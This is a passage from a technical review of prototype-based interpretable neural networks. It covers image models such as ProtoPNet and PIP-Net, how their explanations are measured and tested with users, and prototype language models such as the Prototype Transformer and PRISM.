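Rudin cites the finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Only the MNIST explanations are that short on average. Wrong predictions need longer explanations, perhaps because the leading scores are closer together. A long explanation might therefore be a sign that a prediction is doubtful.

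The paper concludes that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show the ten best matches, are misleading. The average explanation lengths don't quite prove this, because a few very long explanations can raise an average. For correctly classified cars, the average is 12.3 prototypes, so many explanations could still have ten or fewer. The guarantee is also very strict, because it has to hold for every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce.

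Geometry can rule out some of those combinations. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second prototype. This kind of explanation consists of distances between individual patches and prototypes. The average explanation needed 671 distances for correctly classified birds and all 98,000 (49 positions times 2,000 prototypes) for misclassified ones.

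The output layer has a large effect on the length of these explanations. In *Beyond L₂*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other designs. When they listed the highest scores first, explanations needed an average of 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet on CUB, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. They attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its output layer, in which no weight is negative and most are zero.

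The zero weights allow another way to build an explanation, starting with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for the predicted class. These prototypes give the class's exact score. Suppose that score is 12, and a rival class has two other prototypes with weights of 5 and 4. A prototype's similarity score in PIP-Net can't exceed 1, so the rival class can score at most 9, and the explanation can leave out its prototypes.

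On photographs of pets, this method needed 30 prototypes on average. Listing the highest scores first required 131 prototypes for PIP-Net and 99 for ProtoPNet, so PIP-Net's advantage depends on the method as well as the design. Soria and colleagues caution that the designs also differ in other ways, such as the size of the feature space. They add that removing redundant prototypes would shorten all the explanations.

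A weak match can thus outweigh a strong one in PIP-Net's output layer, and the guarantees can still be relatively short. The guarantees are calculated using the weights, so a user can rely on the conclusion, but would need to see the weights to know which matches mattered most.

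## Whether people recognise one concept in each prototype

A user who sees every similarity, weight and product behind a network's decision can check the sum, but still has to work out what each prototype stands for, usually from one or a few patches. This is possible only if the prototype responds to the same thing in different photographs and people can tell what that thing is. Researchers can check the first condition using photographs with labelled parts, but checking the second requires asking people.

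### Does a prototype keep to one part?

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores based on the 15 kinds of body part marked in CUB. For each photograph, the method finds the peak of a prototype's enlarged similarity map, centres a 72-by-72-pixel box on it, and notes which parts lie inside. A prototype is consistent if the same part lies in the box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. The consistency score is the share of a network's prototypes that are consistent.

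Suppose a species has 30 test photographs. If a prototype's box contains an eye in 27 of them, the prototype scores 90% and passes. If the box contains a wing in 20 and a leg in the other 10, the prototype scores 67% and fails.

The stability score compares each photograph with a copy that has random noise added. A prototype scores 60% if the box contains exactly the same parts in both versions for 18 of the 30 photographs. The network's score is the average over its prototypes. These are the results on CUB with a ResNet-34 encoder.

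| Design | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five encoders, so more than two thirds of its prototypes were inconsistent whichever encoder it used. One inconsistent prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo moved between the wing, the belly and the feet.

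Huang and colleagues attribute part of this inconsistency to the output layer. A ProtoPNet prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing without matching the almost identical wing of the field sparrow. In their own network, a prototype counts only towards its own species. They also train the encoder to preserve the spatial layout of its early layers, where each position covers a small area of the image. The two changes raised consistency from 52.9% to 70.6%. Most of the improvement over ProtoPNet came before these changes, from using a dot product, keeping each species' prototypes different from one another and adjusting the training settings.

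They also found that more accurate networks tend to have more consistent prototypes, but not always. With an encoder trained on wildlife photographs, ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy, although only 16.4% of its prototypes were consistent.

Both scores can miss faults in a prototype. The box covers a tenth of a 224 by 224 photograph, enough to hold several parts of a bird's head. A prototype can therefore shift from the beak to the throat and still pass because the eye stays in the box. A prototype that always matches empty background counts as perfectly stable, because its box contains no parts with or without the noise.

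Other researchers have adopted the scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency 4 to 9 points higher than earlier designs on four encoders. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts are known exactly. In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) use the same names for different measures. Their "consistency" is how similar the active concepts are in different images of one class, and their "stability" is how similar the concepts are when extracted from different subsets of the data. Their figure of 51% for ProtoPNet's consistency on CUB is therefore not comparable with Huang and colleagues' figures.

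### Purity

Nauta and colleagues tested PIP-Net by measuring purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches, each 32 by 32 pixels, that contain the centre of the same body part. If seven patches contain the centre of a wing, two the centre of a leg and one no part, the purity is 0.7. These are the averages on CUB's training photographs, and those on the test photographs differ by at most 0.02.

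| Design | Number of prototypes | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 0.13 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet50 | 731 | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 495 | 0.92 |

ProtoPShare is a version of ProtoPNet that merges similar prototypes. Among the four older designs, those with fewer prototypes have lower purity. Nauta and colleagues compare this to their example of the sun and the dog, since a network with few prototypes may use one of them for several concepts. The number of prototypes can't be the whole reason, since ProtoPool and ProtoTree have equally many but differ in purity.

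ProtoTree's score of 0.13 is so low that many of its patches probably contain no marked part. The enlarged map may partly explain this, because it often places ProtoTree's matches off the bird even when they depend on the bird.

Purity and consistency can rank models differently. ProtoPool was more consistent than ProtoPNet with all five encoders, but its purity is lower. Purity uses a patch a fifth the area of Huang and colleagues' box and includes only a prototype's ten best matches, which can come from any species. A prototype can therefore match perfectly in those ten photographs and respond to something else in the eleventh.

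A prototype with low purity can still be easy for people to recognise. Nauta and colleagues point out that one may stand for "anything bright blue" or "tree leaves", neither of which is a body part. Conversely, ten patches that all show wings have a purity of 1 even if the wings have nothing else in common.

### Splitting a mixed prototype

*Personalized Interpretability* describes a way to repair a prototype that mixes two concepts. The method, YoursProtoP, starts from a trained PIP-Net:

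1. It copies the weights that compute the mixed prototype, along with its weights in the output layer, so the network has two identical prototypes.
2. A user or an algorithm sorts the patches that activate the prototype into concept A and concept B. The algorithm also collects reference patches that belong to other prototypes.
3. Training teaches the original to respond to A and the copy to respond to B, and penalises both for responding to the reference patches. The rest of the network stays frozen.

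PIP-Net's scores at each position add up to 1, so a patch that scored 0.9 before the copying scores about 0.47 each on the original prototype and its copy. If the patch shows concept A, training raises the original's score, which lowers the copy's. The method then resets the output weights of the split prototypes and retrains those weights for one pass through the data.

The algorithm looks for prototypes whose patches form two groups, with similar feature vectors within each group and different ones between them. On CUB, splitting the ten most divided prototypes left accuracy at 84.3% and raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90, close to the 0.92 average for all prototypes in Nauta and colleagues' own PIP-Net. On FunnyBirds, where the researchers split more prototypes, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. The method also handles only two concepts at a time.

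Fifty-four people tried splitting prototypes by concept, 18 on each of three datasets. They judged 91.7% of the chosen bird prototypes to be inconsistent, and rated 88.3% as more consistent after the split. For pets the figures were 70.6% and 80.4%, and participants often disagreed about which patch belonged to which concept. The ratings may be too high, because participants were judging the results of their own sorting.

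People can see several concepts in a prototype even when its purity is high. The ten most divided bird prototypes had an average purity of 0.84, yet people saw more than one concept in them nine times out of ten. Two patches can contain the same part and still look like different things, for example because their colours differ.

### HIVE: can people use the explanations?

The largest test of whether people can use these explanations is *HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021). They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them into 19 studies of 50. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain a prediction with a heatmap, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM highlights the regions that mattered to an ordinary network, and BagNet adds up evidence from small regions.

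In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would score 25%. Kim and colleagues used birds, which most people can't identify by species, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

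They also simplified the explanations after trial runs. ProtoPNet's users saw the matching patches but not the weights. ProtoTree's users saw the path through the tree and made only the last two decisions themselves, which led to one of four species. In these results on CUB, the last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four |
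|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

With ProtoTree, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. They did understand decision trees, since they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple one. In the agreement task, ProtoPNet's explanations helped people most to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, but people still believed more than half of the wrong ones.

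Kim and colleagues found that explanations often failed to stop people from believing a model's wrong predictions. They conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong, but the study doesn't establish this because no group saw predictions without explanations. People may simply tend to assume that a computer is right. The researchers left that group out because, with the species names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

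Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation. They looked for a negative value, presumably because rank 1 is the best match, and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, but the reported *p*-values (0.49 and 0.12) are what a test on ten data points would give, probably one for each rank, and such a small test can easily miss a moderate relation. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

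People still liked having explanations. They said they would prefer a model without them only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving.

### Good prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and for showing rectangles that cover more of the image than the network's map highlights. They instead outlined only the highlighted area and asked simpler questions, also on Mechanical Turk. The study covered six prototype networks on images of birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and similar animals. It also covered ACE, which groups image segments by their features in an ordinary network.

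In one experiment, participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype was supposed to mark only an identifying part of the animal or car. Another experiment used the same format, but participants judged whether a prototype and the patch it matched showed the same concept. In the last experiment, participants saw the ten best matches for a photograph and guessed which class the network had chosen.

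| Design | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Network's class guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's and ProtoTree's prototypes but saw a resemblance in well under half of the matches. The gap is clearest in ProtoTree, where the one training patch users see for each prototype usually shows a sensible part of the subject, but the patches the prototype matches often show something else, as ProtoTree's purity of 0.13 on CUB would suggest. Sensible-looking prototypes are therefore poor evidence that "this looks like that" holds for new photographs.

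The similarity figures may be somewhat too low. Participants compared two pairs at a time, and some may have picked just the better pair when both were acceptable. Even ACE's pairs, which came from a single group of similar segments, reached only 30.6%.

The high scores in the last column should be read with caution. Each match came with a class number and a relative score, and the instructions explained that the network decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. A participant could therefore succeed by counting the class numbers without looking at any patches. Davoodi and colleagues also left out photographs for which using only the ten best matches would have changed the network's decision. This was true of 88% of photographs for ProtoPool on CUB.

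*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) used ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles, so that participants didn't need to be bird experts. Fifteen people guessed which class the prototypes they saw belonged to, and were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. But when they knew the class and judged the prototypes one by one, they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying it.

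A few clear prototypes may be enough to identify the class, which would explain these results. Two of ProtoPNet's ten snowmobile prototypes show the whole vehicle, so people can recognise it without the other eight. ProtoTree did worse partly because classes share its prototypes, and many of those on the path to a snowmobile come from pictures of other things. This also helps explain why Davoodi and colleagues' participants liked ProtoTree's prototypes so much better, since they judged whether a patch identified the subject of the photograph it came from.

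Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on computer-generated scenes in which each class had two shapes that no other class had. Both prototypes of a class learned the same shape, rather than one each as the researchers had hoped, because one shape was enough to identify the class. Training on class labels does not require a network to learn every concept that a person would list.

### Readable but unfaithful, faithful but unreadable

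Purity, consistency and user ratings mostly measure plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Suppose a prototype's best matches all lie on hooked beaks. Its purity is 1, and everyone who sees the patches will say "hooked beak". The score at that position may still come from the wing, through leakage, or from traces of JPEG compression. High purity would not reveal this, and might make users less likely to look for it.

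The opposite case is a prototype that responds to both suns and dogs. Its score and contribution can be calculated exactly, but a user who sees the ten best patches, some with suns and some with dogs, can't predict what else will match. Splitting the prototype could make the explanation readable, but it would also change the network, so the new explanation wouldn't describe the network that made the earlier decisions.

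A prototype that is both readable and faithful can expose a fault in the network. *This looks like what?* describes a PIP-Net for skin lesions that had a prototype for coloured patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. People can see at once what the prototype shows and why a doctor should not rely on it.

### Correcting prototypes and describing them

Training can also use people's judgements of the prototypes. In ProtoPDebug, users mark prototypes that show something irrelevant, such as background, and an extra loss term then penalises the network for learning them again. R3 trains a separate model to predict which prototypes people prefer, and uses its ratings to reweight, replace and retrain the prototypes.

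*This looks like what?* warns that accuracy can fall if the features that work best don't match human intuition, and that careless or malicious feedback can damage the model. Both methods also need prototypes that show one thing each, because a user can't sensibly approve or reject a mixture of a beak and a twig. Splitting such prototypes first might help. Feedback based on pictures also can't correct what the pictures don't show. If an encoder leaks information, users may remove a background prototype while the same background still raises the score of a prototype that appears to show a head.

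Some designs, such as PIP-Net, show several patches for each prototype, which helps users rule out wrong guesses about what the prototype represents. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so users can see how much colour mattered, but it doesn't separate shape from texture.

A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, can describe a patch in words, such as "a bird's head with orange and blue colouring". But it has no information about how the prototype network computed its score. *This looks like what?* objects that such a description is added afterwards and shows only what the vision-language model detects in the patch. If the prototype responds to the texture of the feathers, the description of their colour gives the wrong reason for the score, even though it fits the patch.

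The review recommends changing the image and measuring how the score changes. Suppose a prototype scores 4.0 on the bird's head in the original photograph, 3.9 in a grey version and 1.2 in a version with the feathers smoothed out. Texture then affects the score far more than colour does, which is some evidence for a caption that names texture. Smoothing may also remove fine edges that belong to the shape, a common weakness of erasure tests.

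### Where the field stands

The review covers 53 papers from leading venues, found in a January 2026 search, and 42 of them are about images. It identifies the quality and number of prototypes as the main obstacle, and finds that these networks are not yet competitive with ordinary networks that have explanations added afterwards. The number of selected papers rose until 2023 and then fell, which may partly reflect how the search worked.

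Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the quality of the explanations, partly because nobody has settled what counts as one concept. For example, a barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing, which is part of a bird. A prototype that responds to any feather would look mixed in a test based on body parts, but clear to someone who treats "feather" as one concept. Retraining the same design can also produce different prototypes, so a good result for one network may not hold for the next. The review cites the view that the best test is to have domain experts use the explanations in their real work, but researchers rarely do this because of the cost.

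## Language models built with prototypes

A prototype network that compares whole sentences avoids one weakness of image prototype networks, which mark the matching part of an image with a box even though evidence from outside the box can affect the match. With whole sentences, the user can read all the text being compared, but still can't see which words made the two sentences similar.

### Classifying a text by stored examples

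*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, which classifies sequences such as restaurant reviews, heartbeats and proteins. Its encoder reads a review one word at a time, updating a vector that represents the whole review after the last word. The network scores this vector against each prototype with exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between them, so its prototypes are local units. An output layer adds up the scores using non-negative weights. Every few passes through the data, projection replaces each prototype with the vector of a real review.

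For the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", the explanation lists a similarity of 0.69 to the prototype "good food but worst service" and 0.30 to the prototype "service is really slow". Their weights for a negative rating are 2.1 and 1.1, so they add 1.45 and 0.33 to the negative score.

Stored reviews often contain irrelevant words, so ProSeNet searches for a shortened version whose vector stays close to the prototype. It then stores the vector of the shortened text, so users still read exactly the text that the network encoded. Shortening cut the average prototype from 20.1 words to 15.1 with no significant change in accuracy. ProSeNet classified reviews as positive or negative with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for a similar network without prototypes.

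Ming and colleagues also tested the matches on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a review and three prototypes, one of which was the network's best match, and chose the one with the most similar sentiment or "none of the above". Excluding questions where "none of the above" was the most popular answer, the network's match was the most popular choice 61.8% of the time, nearly as often as participants picked that choice themselves (66.7%). This tests how plausible the matches are, but it doesn't show which words they depended on.

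*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a pretrained language model as the encoder to detect propaganda in news sentences. The network has 20 prototypes, one of which represents sentences without propaganda, because such sentences have no typical wording of their own. It scored 0.75 on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms in both classes, and the same language model without prototypes scored equally well.

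Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx's explanations "faithful by design" because the output layer receives only distances to prototypes. But users see the training sentences nearest to each prototype, and ProtoTEx has no projection step to make the prototypes match those sentences, so Hofmann and Hammer's substitution check would be useful for it too. The network also normalises the distances before adding them up. If it normalises them separately for each sentence, as is usual, distances of 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect as 101, 102 and 103, so a sentence far from every prototype could still get a confident label.

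In a user study, ProtoTEx's explanations helped non-experts recognise propaganda, though Jacovi and Goldberg don't accept such help as evidence of faithfulness.

ProtoryNet, which Hong, Wang and Baek (2020) introduced in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, finds the nearest prototype for each sentence in a text and passes the sequence of similarities to a recurrent network. With only about 20 prototypes, it can capture changes in sentiment, such as a review that starts with praise and ends with complaints. In a survey, people found it easier to understand than other prototype methods. Because the recurrent network replaces the weighted sum, users can see the sequence of prototypes but can't calculate how it led to the label.

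ProtoLens, described in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024), picks out the span of text that best matches each prototype and shows it beside a training sentence. This gives users more information about which words mattered. But if the encoder reads the whole text together, information from outside the span may again leak into the span's representation.

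In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati and colleagues (2023) tested whether prototypes make text classifiers harder to fool. They used automatic attacks that misspell words or replace them with near-synonyms, on datasets that included news articles and film reviews. Adding prototypes to a language model generally made its labels more robust, but as with ProtoPNet, a label can stay the same while the prototype matches behind it change.

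### From choosing a label to choosing every word

A language model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates, whereas a classifier chooses once from a short list of labels. Each token needs its own explanation, so a reply of 100 tokens needs 100 explanations.

The output layer also becomes very large. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers a direct copy of ProtoPNet, in which every prototype has a weight for every token. The paper's largest model on one dataset has 16,384 prototypes and 50,259 tokens, so its output layer would need about 823 million weights, over half as many as the rest of the model.

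Projection is also harder to justify. A photograph of a cardinal has one correct label, but "she opened the" could continue with "door", "letter" or "window". Each training passage has only one of these continuations, so a single stored passage is a poor example of what the model should predict. The right token can also depend on one detail, such as a name mentioned two pages earlier, even when the rest of the passage resembles many others.

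### The Prototype Transformer

Most language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which processes each vector separately. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 prototype vectors per layer, each of which controls a channel for passing information forward.

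The write gate takes the dot product of each past token's vector with all 32 prototypes and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. A token might go 70% into one channel, 20% into another and 10% into the rest. At position *i*, channel *k* then holds the average

Σⱼ βₖ^(*i*−*j*) *a*ⱼₖ *v*ⱼ / Σⱼ βₖ^(*i*−*j*) *a*ⱼₖ

where *j* runs over the earlier tokens, *a*ⱼₖ is token *j*'s share in the channel and *v*ⱼ is the information it contributes. The decay βₖ lies between 0 and 1, and training sets it separately for each channel.

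Suppose β is 0.5, a token three places back has a share of 0.9, the latest token has a share of 0.1, and no other token has a share. Their weights are 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing each weight by their total gives the older token 69% of the average and the latest one 31%.

The read gate compares the current token with the same 32 prototypes, after a learned transformation, and uses the resulting shares to mix the channels. The mixture updates the current token's vector. Ordinary attention can retrieve information from any individual earlier token. Because this design can retrieve only 32 averages, it needs less computation for long texts but loses detail.

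Some channels decay within a token or two, while others have half-lives of more than ten tokens. Those with short half-lives tend to respond repeatedly to the same few words, such as "in the" and "of the", although the correlation is weak (−0.22).

### Regions without centres

Ley and colleagues point out that these prototypes serve as communication channels. Training doesn't tie them to examples, so they are not typical cases in the sense used for ProtoPNet. They also lack the kind of centre a local unit has, because each token's share in a channel depends on all the prototypes.

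The token that most strongly activates a channel may look little like the channel's own prototype. For example, a write gate might have only two prototypes, at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and no rescaling of the dot products. A token vector identical to the first prototype has dot products of 1 and 0.8, which give the first channel a share of 55%. The vector (0.32, −0.95) has almost the same length but points about 71 degrees away from the first prototype. It gives the first channel a larger share, 65%, because it is even less like the second prototype.

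The shares always add up to 1, so a token that matches nothing is still divided among the channels. The averaging also hides weak matches. If a channel's only two tokens have weights of 0.001 and 0.002, averaging rescales these to one third and two thirds, and the channel delivers an average at full strength. The read gate can then retrieve a "female" channel that has received no clearly female word.

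The feed-forward steps are the same as in an ordinary transformer. They hold roughly four-fifths of each layer's weights, estimated from the published dimensions, and the channels don't explain what those weights do. By contrast, *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) describes a feed-forward layer rebuilt from fuzzy set operations, such as intersection and set difference, with no loss in language model quality.

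### Performance and themes

Yordanov and colleagues' largest model has 12 layers and roughly 40 million weights. They trained it on about 250 million tokens of educational web text and compared its perplexity with that of models of the same depth and width. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 |
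| Mamba | 26.5 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 |

Mamba and DeltaNet, which also use less computation than full attention, handled long texts better than the Prototype Transformer. When Yordanov and colleagues doubled the context of a smaller Prototype Transformer from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, its perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while the others improved slightly. The researchers suspect that too much information has to pass through the channels, and a version with wider vectors did better.

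To test whether the prototypes stand for anything recognisable, the researchers collected the ten passages that most strongly activated each one at the write gate. The language model GPT-5.1 named the main theme of each set and rated from 1 to 10 how distinct that theme was from others. The prototypes averaged 6.52, compared with 5.91 for features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the LLaMA-style model, 5.02 for that model's attention heads and 3.20 for random groups of ten sentences.

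The prototypes clearly beat the random groups. Their lead over the sparse autoencoder is about a third of a standard deviation and depends on which features represent the autoencoder. Yordanov and colleagues chose the 32 features per layer with the highest variance, from 4,096. They think this favours the autoencoder, but high-variance features may also be broad. Choosing the most frequently active features instead gave 5.52.

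A prototype with a middling score can also have a very loose theme. One prototype scored 6 for "significant risks, problems, or stressors", which GPT-5.1 found in nine of its ten passages. These included stress in crops, glacial earthquakes and faults in semiconductor wiring. Another prototype, for dates and historical periods, scored 9 and is much easier to recognise. Both scores measure plausibility, and a label based on top-scoring passages is little guide to what the prototype does elsewhere.

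### Switching channels off

A better test of faithfulness is to block a channel and see whether the model's predictions change in line with the channel's label. Yordanov and colleagues did this for a prototype that responded to words like "women" and "girls", another that responded to male words, and a control. The changes below are relative to the original probability of "women", so −16.6% means a fall from 3.2% to 2.7%.

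| Words before "women" | Original probability | "Female" channel off | "Male" channel off | Control off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inequalities of | 3.2% | −16.6% | +17.0% | +2.3% |
| empowering | 4.2% | +1.4% | +7.1% | +0.4% |
| protect the rights of | 13.5% | −2.3% | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| equal opportunities for | 10.1% | +3.5% | +2.2% | +0.5% |
| climate change affects | 11.9% | −1.7% | −2.6% | −0.3% |

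The top row fits the labels well, but it comes from the sentence that most strongly activated the "female" prototype. In the other four sentences, which a language model wrote for the test, blocking any of the three channels moved the probability in the same direction. The direction seems to have depended more on the sentence than on the channel's label.

The results for "girls" are more consistent. Its probability fell by around 1% or more in four of seven sentences when the "female" channel was off, and rose in six of seven when the "male" channel was off. But no change outside the original sentence was larger than 4.2%.

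The test on "COVID" used three models trained from different random starting points. Each had a prototype for the pandemic or related diseases, although in a different layer, which suggests that the concept emerges reliably. Its function was less reliable, since blocking the channel in one of the models changed the probability of "COVID" by between −22% and +27%.

Yordanov and colleagues report an average change of −4.5% for "COVID", but they averaged only the most negative of the three models' results for each sentence. The average of all 41 results is about −0.2%, so blocking the channel did not consistently make the word less likely.

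The label with the best evidence is "New Zealand". When Yordanov and colleagues blocked its channel, the probability of "Zealand" fell in all four test sentences, by 10.0% on average and 21.5% at most. Perplexity over the whole sentences rose by up to 3.5%, so blocking the channel also slightly affected the prediction of other words. They tested only four sentences and report no control channel for them.

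The labels may be right even if the effects are small, because information about gender can also reach the output through the feed-forward steps and the connections that carry each token's vector past every layer. But if these other channels can account for most of the prediction, an explanation that covers only one channel leaves out most of the reason for it.

### Clamping the routes

The clamping test measures how much of a change in the model's predictions comes from the gates. Yordanov and colleagues took 3,500 pairs of sentences that differed only in details such as a typo, a synonym or a comma, and measured how much the model's predictions differed within each pair. They then ran the altered sentence again with the gate shares from the original. If this reduces the difference from 0.10 to 0.04, for example, the gates account for 60% of it.

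The average result for each of the seven kinds of alteration was between −9% and +1%. By this measure, clamping the altered sentence to the original routes did not usually bring the predictions closer together. Yordanov and colleagues still conclude that prototypes help make the model robust, because clamping helped in more than half of the pairs for five of the seven kinds.

The averages may understate the role of the gates, because pairs that barely differed at first can produce large negative percentages. The average difference fell from 0.398 to 0.322 for punctuation and from 0.208 to 0.186 for typos, and hardly changed for the other five kinds of edit. The gates therefore explain at most a modest part of how the model reacts to small edits. Swapping the routes between sentences with different meanings would be a more revealing experiment, because the gates should have a larger effect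 there.

### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put a stricter limit on what passes through a language model. They fine-tuned existing transformers to replace the activation at chosen points in each layer with the sum of a few stored vectors, called codes. The network picks the codes most similar to the original activation from a fixed list.

The component passes on only what the codes capture, so a list of the active codes describes its output completely. Neither ProtoPNet's ten best matches nor a labelled channel gives a complete description. The models, which had up to 410 million parameters, became only slightly worse at predicting text.

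Tamkin and colleagues found codes for concepts such as months of the year and negative emotions. They could steer the text towards a topic by switching on its codes, so the codes affect what the model writes. However, several codes are active at once, and their combination can carry information that no single code does. This makes them a distributed code, like the overlapping zones that locate a dot. The exact list of codes is faithful by construction, but the names people give the codes may not be accurate.

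### Prototypes in a larger model

The largest test so far is PRISM, which Ley and colleagues trained with up to 1.6 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. The largest version has about 40 times as many parameters as the Prototype Transformer. PRISM keeps the attention and feed-forward steps unchanged and adds prototypes only at the end.

The transformer produces a final vector *z* for the current position, and PRISM selects the prototypes with the highest cosine similarity to it. It multiplies each selected prototype by its similarity and adds up the results. Whatever is left of *z* is the residual, *r*. The scores for all possible next tokens are then

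*Wz* = *Wr* + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*Wp*ᵢ

where *W* is the ordinary output layer, *p*ᵢ a selected prototype and *a*ᵢ its similarity. Each prototype always favours the same tokens. One favours "streams", "rivers" and "ponds", for instance, and another favours years from the Second World War.

The left side of the equation is what an ordinary transformer computes, so the prototypes don't change the prediction once training is over. The equation would also hold for random stored vectors. It is faithful by construction, but only in the narrowest sense. How much it explains depends on how small the residual is and on what the prototypes represent.

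Ley and colleagues tested the residual in a small model trained on children's stories. Removing it nearly doubled perplexity, from 3.5 to 6.6, while removing the prototypes raised it to about 11,000. The prototypes carry most of the information, but the residual is too important to leave out of an explanation.

The same test gave almost the same result when they trained the stored vectors without the terms that pull prototypes and real token vectors together, so it doesn't distinguish a prototype from an arbitrary direction. The terms did change the meaning of the vectors. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the vector that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the terms, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with them.

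PRISM has no projection step, but its prototypes end up close to real token vectors. In the large models, the average cosine similarity between a prototype and the nearest token vector is at least 0.94. Users can read the training passages around each prototype, but Ley and colleagues have not tested whether retraining the model without those passages would change its predictions.

PRISM performs nearly as well as ordinary language models. After training on 10 billion tokens of one dataset, the largest PRISM averaged 49.0% on seven standard tests, and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 48.9%. On another dataset, PRISM was 2.4 points behind and needed five times as much training text to catch up.

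Ley and colleagues also used the prototypes to reduce sexual content in the model's output. They flagged 86 of 16,384 prototypes by searching the tokens each prototype favoured for keywords, then subtracted five times the flagged prototypes' contributions as the model generated text. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, a language model's rating of sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its rating of writing quality stayed at about 1.0.

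This makes PRISM easy to steer, but it is weak evidence about why the model wrote the original text. Subtracting a contribution once would remove it, while subtracting it five times pushes the model away from the flagged tokens. Directly lowering the same keywords' scores might have worked too, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

PRISM also can't explain how the transformer arrived at *z*. For the words "The Riverwalk in San", one active prototype favours "Francisco", then "Diego", then "Antonio". The Riverwalk is in San Antonio, so this prototype narrows the choice to a few cities but ranks the wrong one first. The information needed to choose correctly must come from the residual or the other active prototypes, and before that from earlier layers, which are as opaque in PRISM as in any other transformer.

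Prototypes work less well when they are added to a model that is already trained. When Ley and colleagues added them to a trained transformer and kept its layers fixed, the average similarity between a prototype and the nearest token vector was at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 for a model trained with prototypes from the start. Both models predicted text about equally well, so the difference was in how their layers arranged the token vectors.

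## Regions in the activations of trained language models

Most language models have no prototypes, but researchers can look for structure that training has produced in a model's activations, which are the vectors it computes. If the activations form clusters, an explanation could still take the form "this looks like that" by showing that the vector for one word lies among the vectors for certain other words. However, the clusters would come from a second model that researchers fit afterwards, so the language model may not use them.

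### Why researchers usually look for directions

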